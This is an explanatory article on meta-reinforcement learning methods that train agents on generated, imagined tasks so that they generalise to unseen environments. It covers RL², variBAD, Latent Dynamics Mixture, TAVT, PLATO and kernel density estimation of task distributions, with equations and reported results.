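# Training reinforcement learners on imagined tasks to prepare them for unseen environments

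## Tasks, task distributions and how a model can imagine a new task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. What it learns tends to work only in conditions like those it trained in, so a robot that has practised on dry floors may do badly on a wet one. Training on imagined tasks is one family of remedies. Researchers fit a generative model (a model that can produce new examples resembling its data) to the tasks the agent has practised on, use it to produce new variants, and train the agent on those too, hoping that some resemble what the agent will meet later.

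### A robot and a hidden goal

A robot might be placed in a room with a goal somewhere on the floor that its sensors cannot detect. It earns reward only by standing on the goal. After a fixed number of steps, it goes back to the start and tries again, with the goal in the same place.

The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, a tuple

$$M = (S, A, R, P, P_0, \gamma, H).$$

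Here $S$ is the set of states (the robot's possible positions) and $A$ is the set of actions (its possible moves). The reward function $R$ gives the reward for each step. The transition function $P$, usually called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state after an action. $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less, and $H$ is the number of steps in one attempt, or episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

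A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, and an ordinary agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right].$$

A task is one such process with its own reward function and dynamics. Moving the goal changes $R$ and waxing the floor changes $P$, so either change makes a new task. The states and actions usually stay the same across tasks, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. A task distribution describes how likely each task is to occur. For the robot, it describes how likely the goal is to be in each location.

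### Learning how to search

An agent that trains on a single goal learns a route, which is useless once the goal moves. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the agent on many tasks so that it learns to solve a new one within a few episodes. The agent learns a meta-policy, which maps its whole history of experience in the current task to its next action. It needs that history because it can't infer the goal's location from its current position, but it can rule out places where it has already found no reward.

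In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) measure a meta-policy by its regret on a task, the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets, averaged over $k$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi_{\text{meta}}, M) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, M}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{meta}}, M}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t} r^{(i)}_t\right].$$

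The policy in the first term effectively has access to the goal's location, so even a perfect searcher has some regret, because it has to use steps to look for the goal. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) instead defines regret as the gap between the agent and the Bayes-optimal policy, which performs as well on average as any policy can when given the task distribution but not the specific task. When the goal lies somewhere on a semicircle, the Bayes-optimal robot walks along the arc until it hits the goal, and goes straight there afterwards. Regret figures under the two definitions are not comparable.

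Most of the work on imagined tasks builds on one of two designs. The simpler is RL², which Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) introduced in *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which has an internal state that carries over from step to step. At each step it receives the environment's current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The internal state persists across all the episodes of one task and resets when a new task begins. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights over many tasks to raise the total reward across all of a task's episodes. Within a task, the weights stay fixed and only the internal state changes. Exploring in the first episode increases the total reward if the later episodes gain more reward than the first one loses.

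This works well on tasks like those in training. Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several levers with unknown odds of paying out. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, it collected an average reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a classical method with an optimality guarantee. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it collected less than the approximation, 438.9 against 463.7.

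The other design separates inferring the task from choosing actions. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses data into a short code with some uncertainty and a decoder reconstructs the data from that code. The variBAD encoder takes the history so far and outputs a belief about the task, expressed as a mean and a spread for a short vector called the task latent. The policy receives this belief along with the current state. During training, the decoder has to predict the rewards and states of the entire run from the latent, including steps the encoder has not yet received, so the latent has to contain the information needed to predict the rest of the task. The decoder is used only during training.

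variBAD was tested on a small grid with a hidden goal. From the third episode onward, it performed as well as a policy that knew the goal's position. An agent that guesses one goal position, walks there, and guesses again needed six episodes to reach that level.

### Why the search fails on new tasks

*Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (Lee and Chung, 2021) illustrates the weakness clearly with a robot on a grid. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step that takes it to the goal or keeps it there, and −0.1 for any other step. The goal stays in place for four episodes of 30 steps each, then moves. It is always in one of 18 cells during training and in one of 27 other cells during testing.

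The best strategy for the training tasks is to sweep the 18 cells, and an agent that has learned this will sweep them in the test too. After finding no reward in any of them, it should try the rest of the grid, but it never faced this situation in training. Lee and Chung attribute the failure to both the encoder, which has not been trained to turn unfamiliar rewards into a latent, and the policy, which has not been trained to act on the resulting latent. In their experiment, RL² and variBAD both reached optimal performance on the training goals by the fourth episode, but variBAD failed on most of the test goals. RL² did fairly well on the test goals early in training, then got worse with more training on the same tasks.

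A learned search habit can be worse than none. Beck and colleagues consider two changes to the semicircle example. If the test goals lie on a larger semicircle, sweeping the old arc is no longer the best plan but may still be better than starting from scratch. If they lie on the opposite semicircle, the habit sends the robot the wrong way and slows its learning.

Other methods keep changing their weights in the new task. The best known, MAML, learns starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary reinforcement learning should suffice. Beck and colleagues argue that such methods can in principle learn any new task given enough data, while recurrent ones cannot. That guarantee is of little use to an agent with only a few episodes, and recurrent methods did better over short trials in the published curves that Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) compare in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.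 For a simulated running robot with unfamiliar target speeds, RL² reached a return of about −150 and MAML no better than −400. VariBAD varied between −100 and −300, compared with about −25 on familiar speeds.

### Two ways to sort a shift

The support of a task distribution is the set of tasks with a probability above zero. An in-support shift changes how often tasks occur, but every test task was possible in training. An out-of-support shift introduces tasks that had zero probability in training. Either kind of shift may affect the rewards or the dynamics. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of heavy rain that makes a racing track slippery. The car handles differently, but the finish line stays in the same place.

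Ajay and colleagues tested all four combinations in simulation. A four-legged robot had to find a goal at an unknown distance, and a simpler robot had to reach a fixed goal through an unknown wind.

| What changes | Training, in-support case | Training, out-of-support case | Hardest test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (goal distance) | exponential, rate 5 | uniform, 0 to 0.5 | 0.65 to 0.7 |
| Dynamics (wind speed) | exponential, rate 40 | uniform, 0 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.09 |

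The test tasks in each row are the same in both cases, so the kind of shift they represent depends only on the training distribution. Under the exponential distribution, a goal between 0.65 and 0.7 away is possible but appears in fewer than one in a hundred training tasks, while under the uniform distribution it never appears.

The two kinds of shift call for different remedies. For an in-support shift, Ajay and colleagues give more weight to rare training tasks, without imagining new ones. Reweighting doesn't work for an out-of-support shift because the training set contains no such tasks to reweight. In practice the line is somewhat blurred, since a finite sample of training tasks will miss many that could have been drawn. Rimon and colleagues set out to fill that gap.

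### Building the task model

Most imagined tasks come from a generative model closely related to the one in variBAD. Ajay and colleagues describe it simply, in four steps.

1. Collect trajectories (records of states, actions and rewards) from an agent at work on the training tasks.
2. Feed each trajectory $h$ to an encoder $q_\psi(z \mid h)$, which outputs a distribution over the task latent $z$.
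3. Draw a $z$ and feed it to a decoder along with a state and an action. If the tasks differ in their rewards, the decoder $r_\omega(s, a, z)$ predicts the reward. If they differ in their dynamics, a decoder $p_\omega(s, a, z)$ predicts the next state.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the loss, which for rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\psi(z \mid h)}\left[\sum_{t}\big(r_\omega(s_t, a_t, z) - r_t\big)^2\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z \mid h)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\right].$$

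For dynamics, the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next state replaces the squared reward error.

The first term is prediction error. It pushes the latents of different tasks apart, because the decoder cannot predict the reward's location correctly if two goals share a latent. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here a unit Gaussian (a bell curve in each dimension with mean 0 and variance 1). For a single dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$, which grows as the mean moves away from zero or the standard deviation shrinks below 1. This term pulls the latents together around zero so that they overlap. Without it, the encoder could scatter them anywhere, and a random draw would probably land where the decoder had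 no training. VariBAD instead compares each belief with the one from the previous step, and uses the unit Gaussian only at the start.

A method imagines a task by drawing a latent $z$ from the Gaussian and holding it fixed. The agent acts in the environment as usual, but after every step the decoder's output, $r_\omega(s, a, z)$, replaces the environment's reward. The robot can then find reward at a spot where nobody placed a goal. Draws from the unit Gaussian should give tasks much like the training ones. Getting less familiar tasks requires moving the latent, and the methods differ mainly in how they move it. Lee and Chung's Latent Dynamics Mixture blends the latents of several training tasks, while DiAMetR, by Ajay and colleagues, shifts the whole distribution of latents toward tasks the agent handles badly.

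Only part of such a task is imaginary. When the decoder supplies rewards, the original environment (in these papers a physics simulator) still determines where each move leads. The model might put a goal in an unreasonable place, but it cannot let the robot walk through a wall. When the decoder supplies dynamics, the reward rule stays real and the model produces every next state. This is riskier because each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors carry forward.

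The loss measures prediction error only on training trajectories, so it doesn't ensure sensible results away from the data. A latent halfway between "goal to the east" and "goal to the north" may decode to a goal in the northeast, to two faint goals, or to no goal at all. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) lists this among the faults of earlier work, whose generated tasks often failed to capture the character of real ones.

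Learned task generators replace an older practice called domain randomisation. An engineer picks some simulator parameters, such as friction, mass or lighting, sets a range for each by hand, and trains the agent on random draws from those ranges. This requires access to the simulator's settings and a good guess about which of them will matter. Lee and Chung mention an intermediate method, SimOpt, which tunes the randomisation with a few runs in the real world. A learned generator needs only trajectories, but those trajectories may limit the tasks it can produce. An engineer who expects ice can widen the friction range even if no training run involved ice, but a generator trained on tasks where only the goal moves has no obvious way to come up with a slippery floor.

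One way to prepare an agent for unseen environments is to mix known tasks into new ones, as Lee and Chung do. Rimon and colleagues instead estimate the distribution that produced the training tasks and draw more tasks from it. Ajay and colleagues train the agent on the task distribution where it performs worst, within a chosen distance of the training distribution. A more recent approach uses large pretrained world models to generate whole environments. A fifth is to wait for the new environment and adapt the agent using data from it. These approaches differ on whether imagined shifts resemble real ones and on what happens to the agent when the imagined tasks are wrong.

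## Mixing known tasks to make new ones

Tasks in the same family usually share most of their structure. A robot that practises walking east and walking north uses the same legs on the same floor, and only the rewarded direction differs. If a generative model has learned the shared structure and confined the difference to the task latent, a latent partway between the two should decode to a task with the same rules and a direction in between. In Lee and Chung's example, there are four training tasks, one for each compass point, and mixing them in different proportions can produce any direction.

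### Fourteen real tasks and two blended ones

Latent Dynamics Mixture runs 16 copies of the agent, called workers, in parallel. They share one meta-policy with the RL² design and one task model like variBAD's. Fourteen normal workers each draw a training task at the start of each round and learn from its real rewards. The other two, the mixture workers, get their rewards from the task model's decoder, which receives a blend of the normal workers' latents. These imagined rewards train only the meta-policy, while the encoder and decoder learn only from real trajectories.

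With $n$ normal workers, the blended latent is

$$\hat z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \beta d_i - \frac{\beta - 1}{n}, \qquad (d_1,\dots,d_n) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1).$$

This Dirichlet distribution produces $n$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1, with every such combination equally likely. The weights $\alpha_i$ also add up to 1 for any $\beta$. When $\beta = 1$, the weights are the Dirichlet numbers, so the blend is an ordinary weighted average. A larger $\beta$ allows negative weights and weights above 1.

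With two tasks, $\beta = 2$ and a Dirichlet sample of (0.8, 0.2), the weights are $2 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 1.1$ and $2 \times 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.1$. If the latent were the distance to the goal, 3 metres in the first task and 1 metre in the second, the blend would extrapolate beyond both tasks and put the goal at $1.1 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 1 = 3.2$ metres. With $\beta = 1$, the same sample would interpolate between them and put the goal at 2.6 metres.

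Rearranging the formula makes the role of $\beta$ clearer. If $\bar z$ is the plain average of the latents and $z_d$ is the blend for $\beta = 1$, then

$$\hat z = \bar z + \beta\,(z_d - \bar z).$$

$\beta$ stretches the blend away from the average task. Some stretching may be necessary even for interpolation, because an average of 14 latents usually lies near the middle. The standard deviation of $z_d$ around $\bar z$ is only $1/\sqrt{15}$, or about a quarter, of the latents' own standard deviation. When Lee and Chung placed the training goals all around the robot's starting point, most blends with $\beta = 1$ put the goal near the start, so they used $\beta = 2$ for that task. They kept $\beta = 1$ for most others, after trying values from 0.5 to 2.5.

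In practice, the method draws separate weights for each coordinate of the latent. With $\beta = 1$, each coordinate of a blend therefore stays within its training range, but the blend as a whole can still fall outside the convex hull of the training latents.

### Why the decoder needs dropout

Blending latents only helps if the decoder uses them. In the gridworld, the decoder's only other input is the cell the robot just entered. No test cell holds a goal in training, so the decoder can fit the training data by outputting zero reward for those cells regardless of the latent. Given a blended latent, it then puts high rewards only on the training goals.

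Lee and Chung address this with dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of a network's input during training. They apply it to every decoder input except the latent, at a rate of 0.7 in the gridworld and 0.5 in the robot simulations. Because the cell is often missing, the decoder has to base its prediction on the latent. Without dropout, Latent Dynamics Mixture did only slightly better than RL² on the test goals. Performance improved as the rate rose to 0.7 and fell at 0.9, when the decoder had trouble learning anything.

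The same method didn't work on the policy, as RL² with dropout on its own input failed to train stably. Lee and Chung think this is because predicting one step's reward is much easier than learning which actions lead to reward over many steps. They also had to give the policy its own encoder, because sharing one with the dropout-trained decoder made the policy unstable.

Some of the novelty in the imagined tasks probably comes from dropout rather than mixing. Dropout often leaves the decoder without full information about which cell the robot is in, so it assigns some reward to cells that never held a goal. Lee and Chung credit dropout for the high rewards on test cells. None of their ablations separates the two effects by training the agent on rewards decoded from unmixed latents.

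### Results in the gridworld

By the fourth episode, the agent reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average. It searched the 18 training cells first, then the others, and from the second episode on it went straight to the goal it had found. RL² and variBAD mostly failed to learn this behaviour. The imagined reward maps did not reproduce the test tasks exactly, but training on them led the agent to search where the test goals were.

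Most of the test cells lie between an inner and an outer group of training cells, so this largely tests interpolation. For a second experiment, Lee and Chung moved the outermost training cells inward, which left some test goals beyond all the training goals. With $\beta$ at 1 or 1.5, the agent did well on the test goals between the training goals. As $\beta$ increased, returns fell on those goals and rose on the outer ones, so choosing $\beta$ requires guessing where the unseen tasks will lie.

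### Results on simulated robots

Lee and Chung then used MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. The "ant" is a four-legged robot and the "half-cheetah" is a two-legged runner.

| Task | Training values | Test values | Values used in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | all four |
| Ant, distance to goal | 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3 | 1 to 2.5 | 1.75 |
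| Half-cheetah, target speed | 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 |

The test values for the ant's goal and the cheetah's speed lie between two training ranges, and the test directions lie between the training directions. On all three tasks, Latent Dynamics Mixture got higher returns than every method without access to the test tasks, and on some it matched an agent trained on them. Mixreg, an older technique that averages observations and rewards from different tasks, beat RL² in the gridworld but did worse on the robots, which supports mixing latents rather than raw data.

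A cheetah learning to run at a speed of 3 or more has to pass through all the test speeds on the way, so the test is less unfamiliar than the table suggests. Lee and Chung raise a similar objection about the ant, which walks across the test goals to reach more distant ones. They answer that the robots never learn to stay at those goals or hold those speeds, or to recognise from the rewards that they should.

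The benefit can also fade with training. With two mixture workers out of 16, the cheetah's test return started above that of RL² but soon fell to the same level, as the real tasks began to dominate the policy's updates. With five mixture workers, the agent had trouble learning the training tasks. Lee and Chung chose four for the cheetah. Training took 31 hours, compared with 25 for RL² and 10 for variBAD.

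All of these tasks vary along a direction, a distance or a speed, where a midpoint makes sense. Even then the midpoint can be wrong. Rimon and colleagues found that mixing does worse than estimating the task distribution when the goals lie on a semicircle. Other families of tasks have no natural midpoint. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, one task is to pull a lever and another is to open a door. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots the latents its model learned for 15 Meta-World tasks, and these two are near opposite ends of one axis, but it is hard to see what task would lie halfway between them.

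*Parameterizing Non-Parametric Meta-Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Subtask Decomposition* (2023) breaks each task into elementary subtasks. Its model represents a task by the subtasks it contains, and the imagined tasks are new combinations of these subtasks. The agent can then reuse what it learned about a subtask in one setting when that subtask appears in another.

### Arranging the latents before mixing them

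*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (TAVT) keeps Lee and Chung's weight formula but changes almost everything else. The paper criticizes Latent Dynamics Mixture on three grounds. First, its latents are badly arranged. When the ant has to find a goal, the latents of the training tasks form separate groups, but those of the test tasks are scattered or out of order, so a blend of two latents may not correspond to anything sensible. Second, the imagined data do not match the latent that produced them. When the encoder processes rewards that the decoder generated from a blended latent, it often returns a quite different one. Third, the method generates only imagined rewards, which don't help when the unseen tasks differ in their dynamics.

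To arrange the latents, TAVT defines a distance between tasks, adapted from a measure called the bisimulation metric:

$$d(M_i, M_j) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\,|R_i(s,a) - R_j(s,a)| + \eta\, W_2\big(P_i(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_j(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The average runs over states and actions from stored experience. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If both tasks are deterministic, $W_2$ is the distance between their next states. The constant $\eta$ sets how much dynamics count relative to rewards, and is 0.1 in the MuJoCo experiments. Two tasks are at distance zero only if they have the same rewards and dynamics.

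The encoder then learns to make the distance between two latents equal the distance between their tasks by minimizing $(|z_i - z_j| - d(M_i, M_j))^2$. Suppose a cheetah robot's reward is the negative of the gap between its speed and a target speed. When its speed is outside the range between two targets, the rewards for targets 1 and 2 differ by 1, and those for targets 1 and 3 differ by 2. Latents that match these distances have to line up roughly by target speed, so a blend of the latents for targets 1 and 3 should land near the latent for target 2. The paper's plots show such a line for the cheetah and another for a walking robot whose body mass varies.

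The true rewards and dynamics are unknown, so TAVT computes the distance from the predictions of a second decoder. This decoder receives the task's index number instead of the latent, because the latents keep shifting during training. At test time the encoder has only a few exploratory episodes from the new task, so TAVT uses another loss to train the latents from such episodes to match the steadier ones from the main policy's stored experience.

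### Making the imagined data fit the task

To generate data for an imagined task, TAVT takes stored real states and actions and has the decoder predict the rewards and next states under a blended latent $z^\alpha$. The encoder then estimates the latent from this data, giving $\hat z^\alpha$. The task-preserving loss is the squared difference between the two, $(\hat z^\alpha - z^\alpha)^2$. Reducing this loss should bring the encoder's estimate for imagined "northeast" data closer to the "northeast" latent.

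That alone doesn't make the data realistic, since an encoder and decoder could be consistent with each other even if the generated data looked nothing like real experience. TAVT therefore adds a discriminator, a network that learns to score real data higher than generated data, while the decoder learns to raise the scores of its output. There is no real data from the blended tasks, so the discriminator can only compare the decoder's output with data from the training tasks. It can push the decoder toward output that resembles real experience in general, but it can't check whether the rewards are right for northeast.

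Errors in predicted next states can also accumulate in the critic, the network that estimates how much return will follow from an action. TAVT predicts one step at a time from real states, which keeps errors from accumulating along an imagined trajectory, but the critic learns partly from its own estimate for the next state. If the decoder produces an unrealistic next state, the critic may greatly overestimate the return from it, and the error spreads to the states that lead there.

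The paper's answer, state regularisation, is to mix each imagined next state with the real one from storage:

$$s'_{\text{reg}} = \epsilon\,\hat s' + (1 - \epsilon)\,s'.$$

TAVT worked best with $\epsilon = 0.1$, which means that nine-tenths of each "imagined" next state comes from a real training task and only one-tenth from the decoder's prediction. If a robot actually moved forward 0.50 metres and the decoder predicts 0.70 for the imagined task, the critic learns from 0.52. For robots with varying body mass, this mix gave higher test returns and less overestimation than using the prediction in full.

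### What TAVT gains, and from what

*Task-Aware Virtual Training* compares its method with eight others on six MuJoCo task families and reports that it earned the highest returns on unfamiliar tasks. In three families, which vary the cheetah's speed, the ant's goal and the walking robot's mass, its returns were close to those of an agent trained on the test tasks. Latent Dynamics Mixture failed on the two families with varying mass, as expected of a method that imagines only rewards.

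The hardest task family for the other methods had two training directions for the ant, 0° and 90°, and test directions of 45°, 135° and 315°. TAVT mixes two tasks at a time with $\beta = 2$, so the weights run from −0.5 to 1.5. If the latent varied evenly with the angle, the mixed tasks would cover −45° to 135°, a range that includes 45° and has the other two test directions at its ends, since 315° is the same as −45°. If the latent stored the direction as a pair of coordinates instead, they would reach only about 18° beyond the training directions. How far a given $\beta$ extrapolates therefore depends on how the encoder learns to represent direction.

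The Meta-World results are easier to compare. The robot arm has to reach a point, or push an object to one, within a box divided into 125 cells. In the "inner" tests, the agent trains on goals in the outer cells and is tested on goals in the central 27. The "outer" tests swap the two sets. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs. Amago is a transformer-based agent that uses no imagined tasks.

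| Goals | RL² | variBAD | Latent Dynamics Mixture | Amago | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, familiar region | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Reach, inner | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reach, outer | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Push, familiar region | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Push, inner | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Push, outer | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

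Over the four tests with unfamiliar goals, TAVT succeeds 96% of the time on average, compared with 79% for Latent Dynamics Mixture and 78% for variBAD, which trains without imagined tasks. Latent Dynamics Mixture, the older form of mixing, thus shows almost no benefit over variBAD, though the gaps on individual tests are within the variation between runs. The outer tests also require only modest extrapolation, since the farthest test goals along each side of the box are a third farther from the centre than the edge of the training region.

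TAVT's lead does not come entirely from imagined tasks. The method builds on an older one, PEARL, which succeeded on only 48% of Reach tasks and 61% of Push tasks even with familiar goals, while TAVT reached 98% on both. TAVT also explores differently. During exploratory episodes, it acts on a blended latent and draws a new one every few steps (20 in MuJoCo), so it explores more widely before it has to infer which task it is in.

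The ablations give better evidence on the imagined tasks themselves. On the cheetah and the walking robot, returns dropped when the researchers removed the imagined tasks, the discriminator and task-preserving losses, or the loss that matches exploratory latents to stored ones. Returns also dropped when they replaced the whole scheme with Lee and Chung's method of reconstruction and dropout. Every altered version that still imagined tasks also produced data less like what the real test tasks would give.

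A $\beta$ of 2 beat 1 and 3 on all three task families in the comparison, even though their test tasks all lie between training ranges. With $\beta = 1$, the exploring ant stayed too close to the middle, and with $\beta = 3$, it went past the area where goals could be. TAVT also trains more slowly, uses more memory and has many settings to tune.

### Pushing outward instead of blending

Later work also focuses on how the latents are arranged. In *Enhancing the Policy Generalization on OOD Tasks*, Li, Lin and colleagues argue that most earlier methods ignore the structure of the latent space when they extrapolate, and so produce biased and blurred data. Their method first trains the model to keep tasks clearly separated, then uses it to generate extra trajectories. They report that it completes unfamiliar MuJoCo and Meta-World tasks 60% more accurately than the best existing method and cuts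 exploration time by 63%.

Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, drop blending altogether. Their method, PLATO, works offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It takes the latent $z$ of a single training task and moves it directly away from the centre of the training latents:

$$z^{\text{aug}} = z + \alpha\,\sigma_d \left(\frac{d}{\bar d}\right)^{2} \hat n.$$

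Here $d$ is the latent's distance from the centre, $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances, $\hat n$ is the outward direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. A latent at twice the average distance moves four times as far as one at the average distance, so most of the change happens at the edge of the training set. An ensemble of decoders then generates a short imagined trajectory at the new latent. The policy learns less from steps where the decoders disagree, and the critic learns only from real data.

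PLATO assumes that unseen tasks lie outside the range of the training tasks. This assumption fits a robot that has to carry more weight than it did in training, but not Lee and Chung's cheetah, whose test speeds fall in a gap between its training speeds.

Jeong and colleagues compared PLATO with five other offline methods on eight task families, holding out part of each family's range. The table shows average returns for PLATO and for CSRO, the method PLATO takes its encoder from.

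| Task family | CSRO, held-out tasks | PLATO, held-out tasks | PLATO, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | −17 | 139 | 617 |
| Ant, goal | −527 | −472 | −215 |
| Cheetah, speed | −188 | −179 | −61 |
| Humanoid, direction | 624 | 806 | 858 |
| Hopper, mass | 494 | 508 | 584 |
| Hopper, friction | 358 | 369 | 526 |
| Walker, mass | 315 | 401 | 507 |
| Walker, friction | 361 | 649 | 682 |

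PLATO had the highest average return of the six methods on the held-out tasks in every family. On the humanoid and the walker with varying friction, it did nearly as well as on familiar tasks. On the cheetah and the ant, most of the gap between familiar and held-out tasks remained. The comparison includes neither Latent Dynamics Mixture nor TAVT, so it doesn't show whether pushing outward works better than blending.

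The direction of the push seems to matter, though not always. When Jeong and colleagues replaced the outward direction with a random one, returns fell in five of six families and rose in the sixth, the humanoid. They also checked, for the ant's directions, whether tasks with more distant latents are harder for an agent trained without imagined tasks. Difficulty had almost no rank correlation with distance from the centre (−0.02), but it had a correlation of 0.55 with disagreement among the decoders. These results don't show whether such latents resemble the changes a robot would meet in reality.

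## Estimating the real task distribution and sampling more of it

Stretching a blend or pushing a latent outward requires guessing where the unseen tasks lie. Some researchers prefer to avoid this guess. They think agents fail on new tasks mainly because they trained on too few tasks and memorised them. They therefore want a generator to produce more tasks from the distribution that the training tasks came from, matching how often each kind of task occurs and adding no shift.

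### How an agent memorises its tasks

Much of this work trains agents on levels, which are environment instances made by setting a simulator's parameters, such as the position of every wall in a maze. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the agent sees only the tiles next to it, and following blue tiles leads to the goal in every level. One of the three training levels also has a shortcut along black tiles, and the agent can recognise this level by its opening view. If it learns to take the shortcut whenever it sees that view, it will go the wrong way in a new level that has the same view but no shortcut.

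Garcin and colleagues measured how much agents learn about which level they are in, using Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels per game, then fitted a simple classifier to identify the current level from the agent's internal representation. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Agents whose representations contained more information about the level also tended to have a larger generalisation gap, with a correlation of 0.6 across games and training methods.

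The generalisation gap is the agent's average return on its training levels minus its average return on held-out levels:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} V_x^{\pi} - \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} V_x^{\pi},$$

where $V_x^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $x$. Both sets of levels come from the same distribution, so a gap points to memorisation rather than a change in the tasks. An existing theorem puts a ceiling on it:

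$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(L;\pi)}.$$

$D$ is the range of possible returns and $|L|$ is the number of training levels. $I(L;\pi)$ is the mutual information between $L$ and $\pi$, or how much the agent's actions reveal about which level it is in. The upper bound falls if there are more levels or if the agent's behaviour depends less on recognising them. Collecting enough real levels can be expensive. Even in simple games, closing the gap takes more than 10,000 levels, according to *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post by DRED's developers.

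### A bump on every known task

Rimon and colleagues estimate the distribution directly. They describe each task by a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers. When a goal lies somewhere on a half-circle, one number is enough: the angle. Given $n$ training tasks $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, they use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each known task and averages the curves:

$$\hat f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n\,(h\sqrt{2\pi})^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\theta - \theta_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

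Sampling from this estimate means picking a training task at random and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $h$, called the bandwidth. The result stays close to one real task, unlike a blend of many tasks. If $h$ is too small, the new tasks are near-copies of the training tasks, and if it is too large, many of them could never occur. The best bandwidth shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

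The agent then looks for the policy that does best on average over tasks drawn from $\hat f$. That policy would be Bayes-optimal if $\hat f$ were the true distribution $f$.

### From estimation error to regret

Rimon and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards. Let $C_{\max}$ be the largest cost of one step and $T$ the number of steps the agent spends in a task, so the total cost is at most $C_{\max}T$. Their main lemma limits the regret of the policy $\hat\pi$ that is best for the estimate:

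$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,C_{\max}\,T\,\lVert f - \hat f\rVert_1.$$

The last factor is the L1 error, the total absolute difference between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap.

The proof is short. Write $\mathcal{L}_f(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy when tasks come from $f$. Replacing $f$ with $\hat f$ changes this cost by at most $A = C_{\max}T\lVert f - \hat f\rVert_1$, whatever the policy, because no task can cost more than $C_{\max}T$. If $\pi^*$ is the Bayes-optimal policy for the true distribution, then

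$$\mathcal{L}_f(\hat\pi) \le \mathcal{L}_{\hat f}(\hat\pi) + A \le \mathcal{L}_{\hat f}(\pi^*) + A \le \mathcal{L}_f(\pi^*) + 2A.$$

The first and last steps each replace one distribution with the other, which loosens the bound by $A$. The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat f$.

Suppose a goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, but we estimate a 60% chance that it is on the left. The L1 error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the regret is at most 40% of the largest possible cost. The actual regret would probably be far smaller, since a slightly wrong estimate may only change which side the robot searches first. If costs cannot be negative, the lemma's bound is uninformative once the L1 error reaches one half.

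How fast the error shrinks depends on the number of training tasks and on $d$. Rimon and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1 - 1/n$,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,C_{\max}\,T\,|\Theta|\,C_d \left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha + d)}.$$

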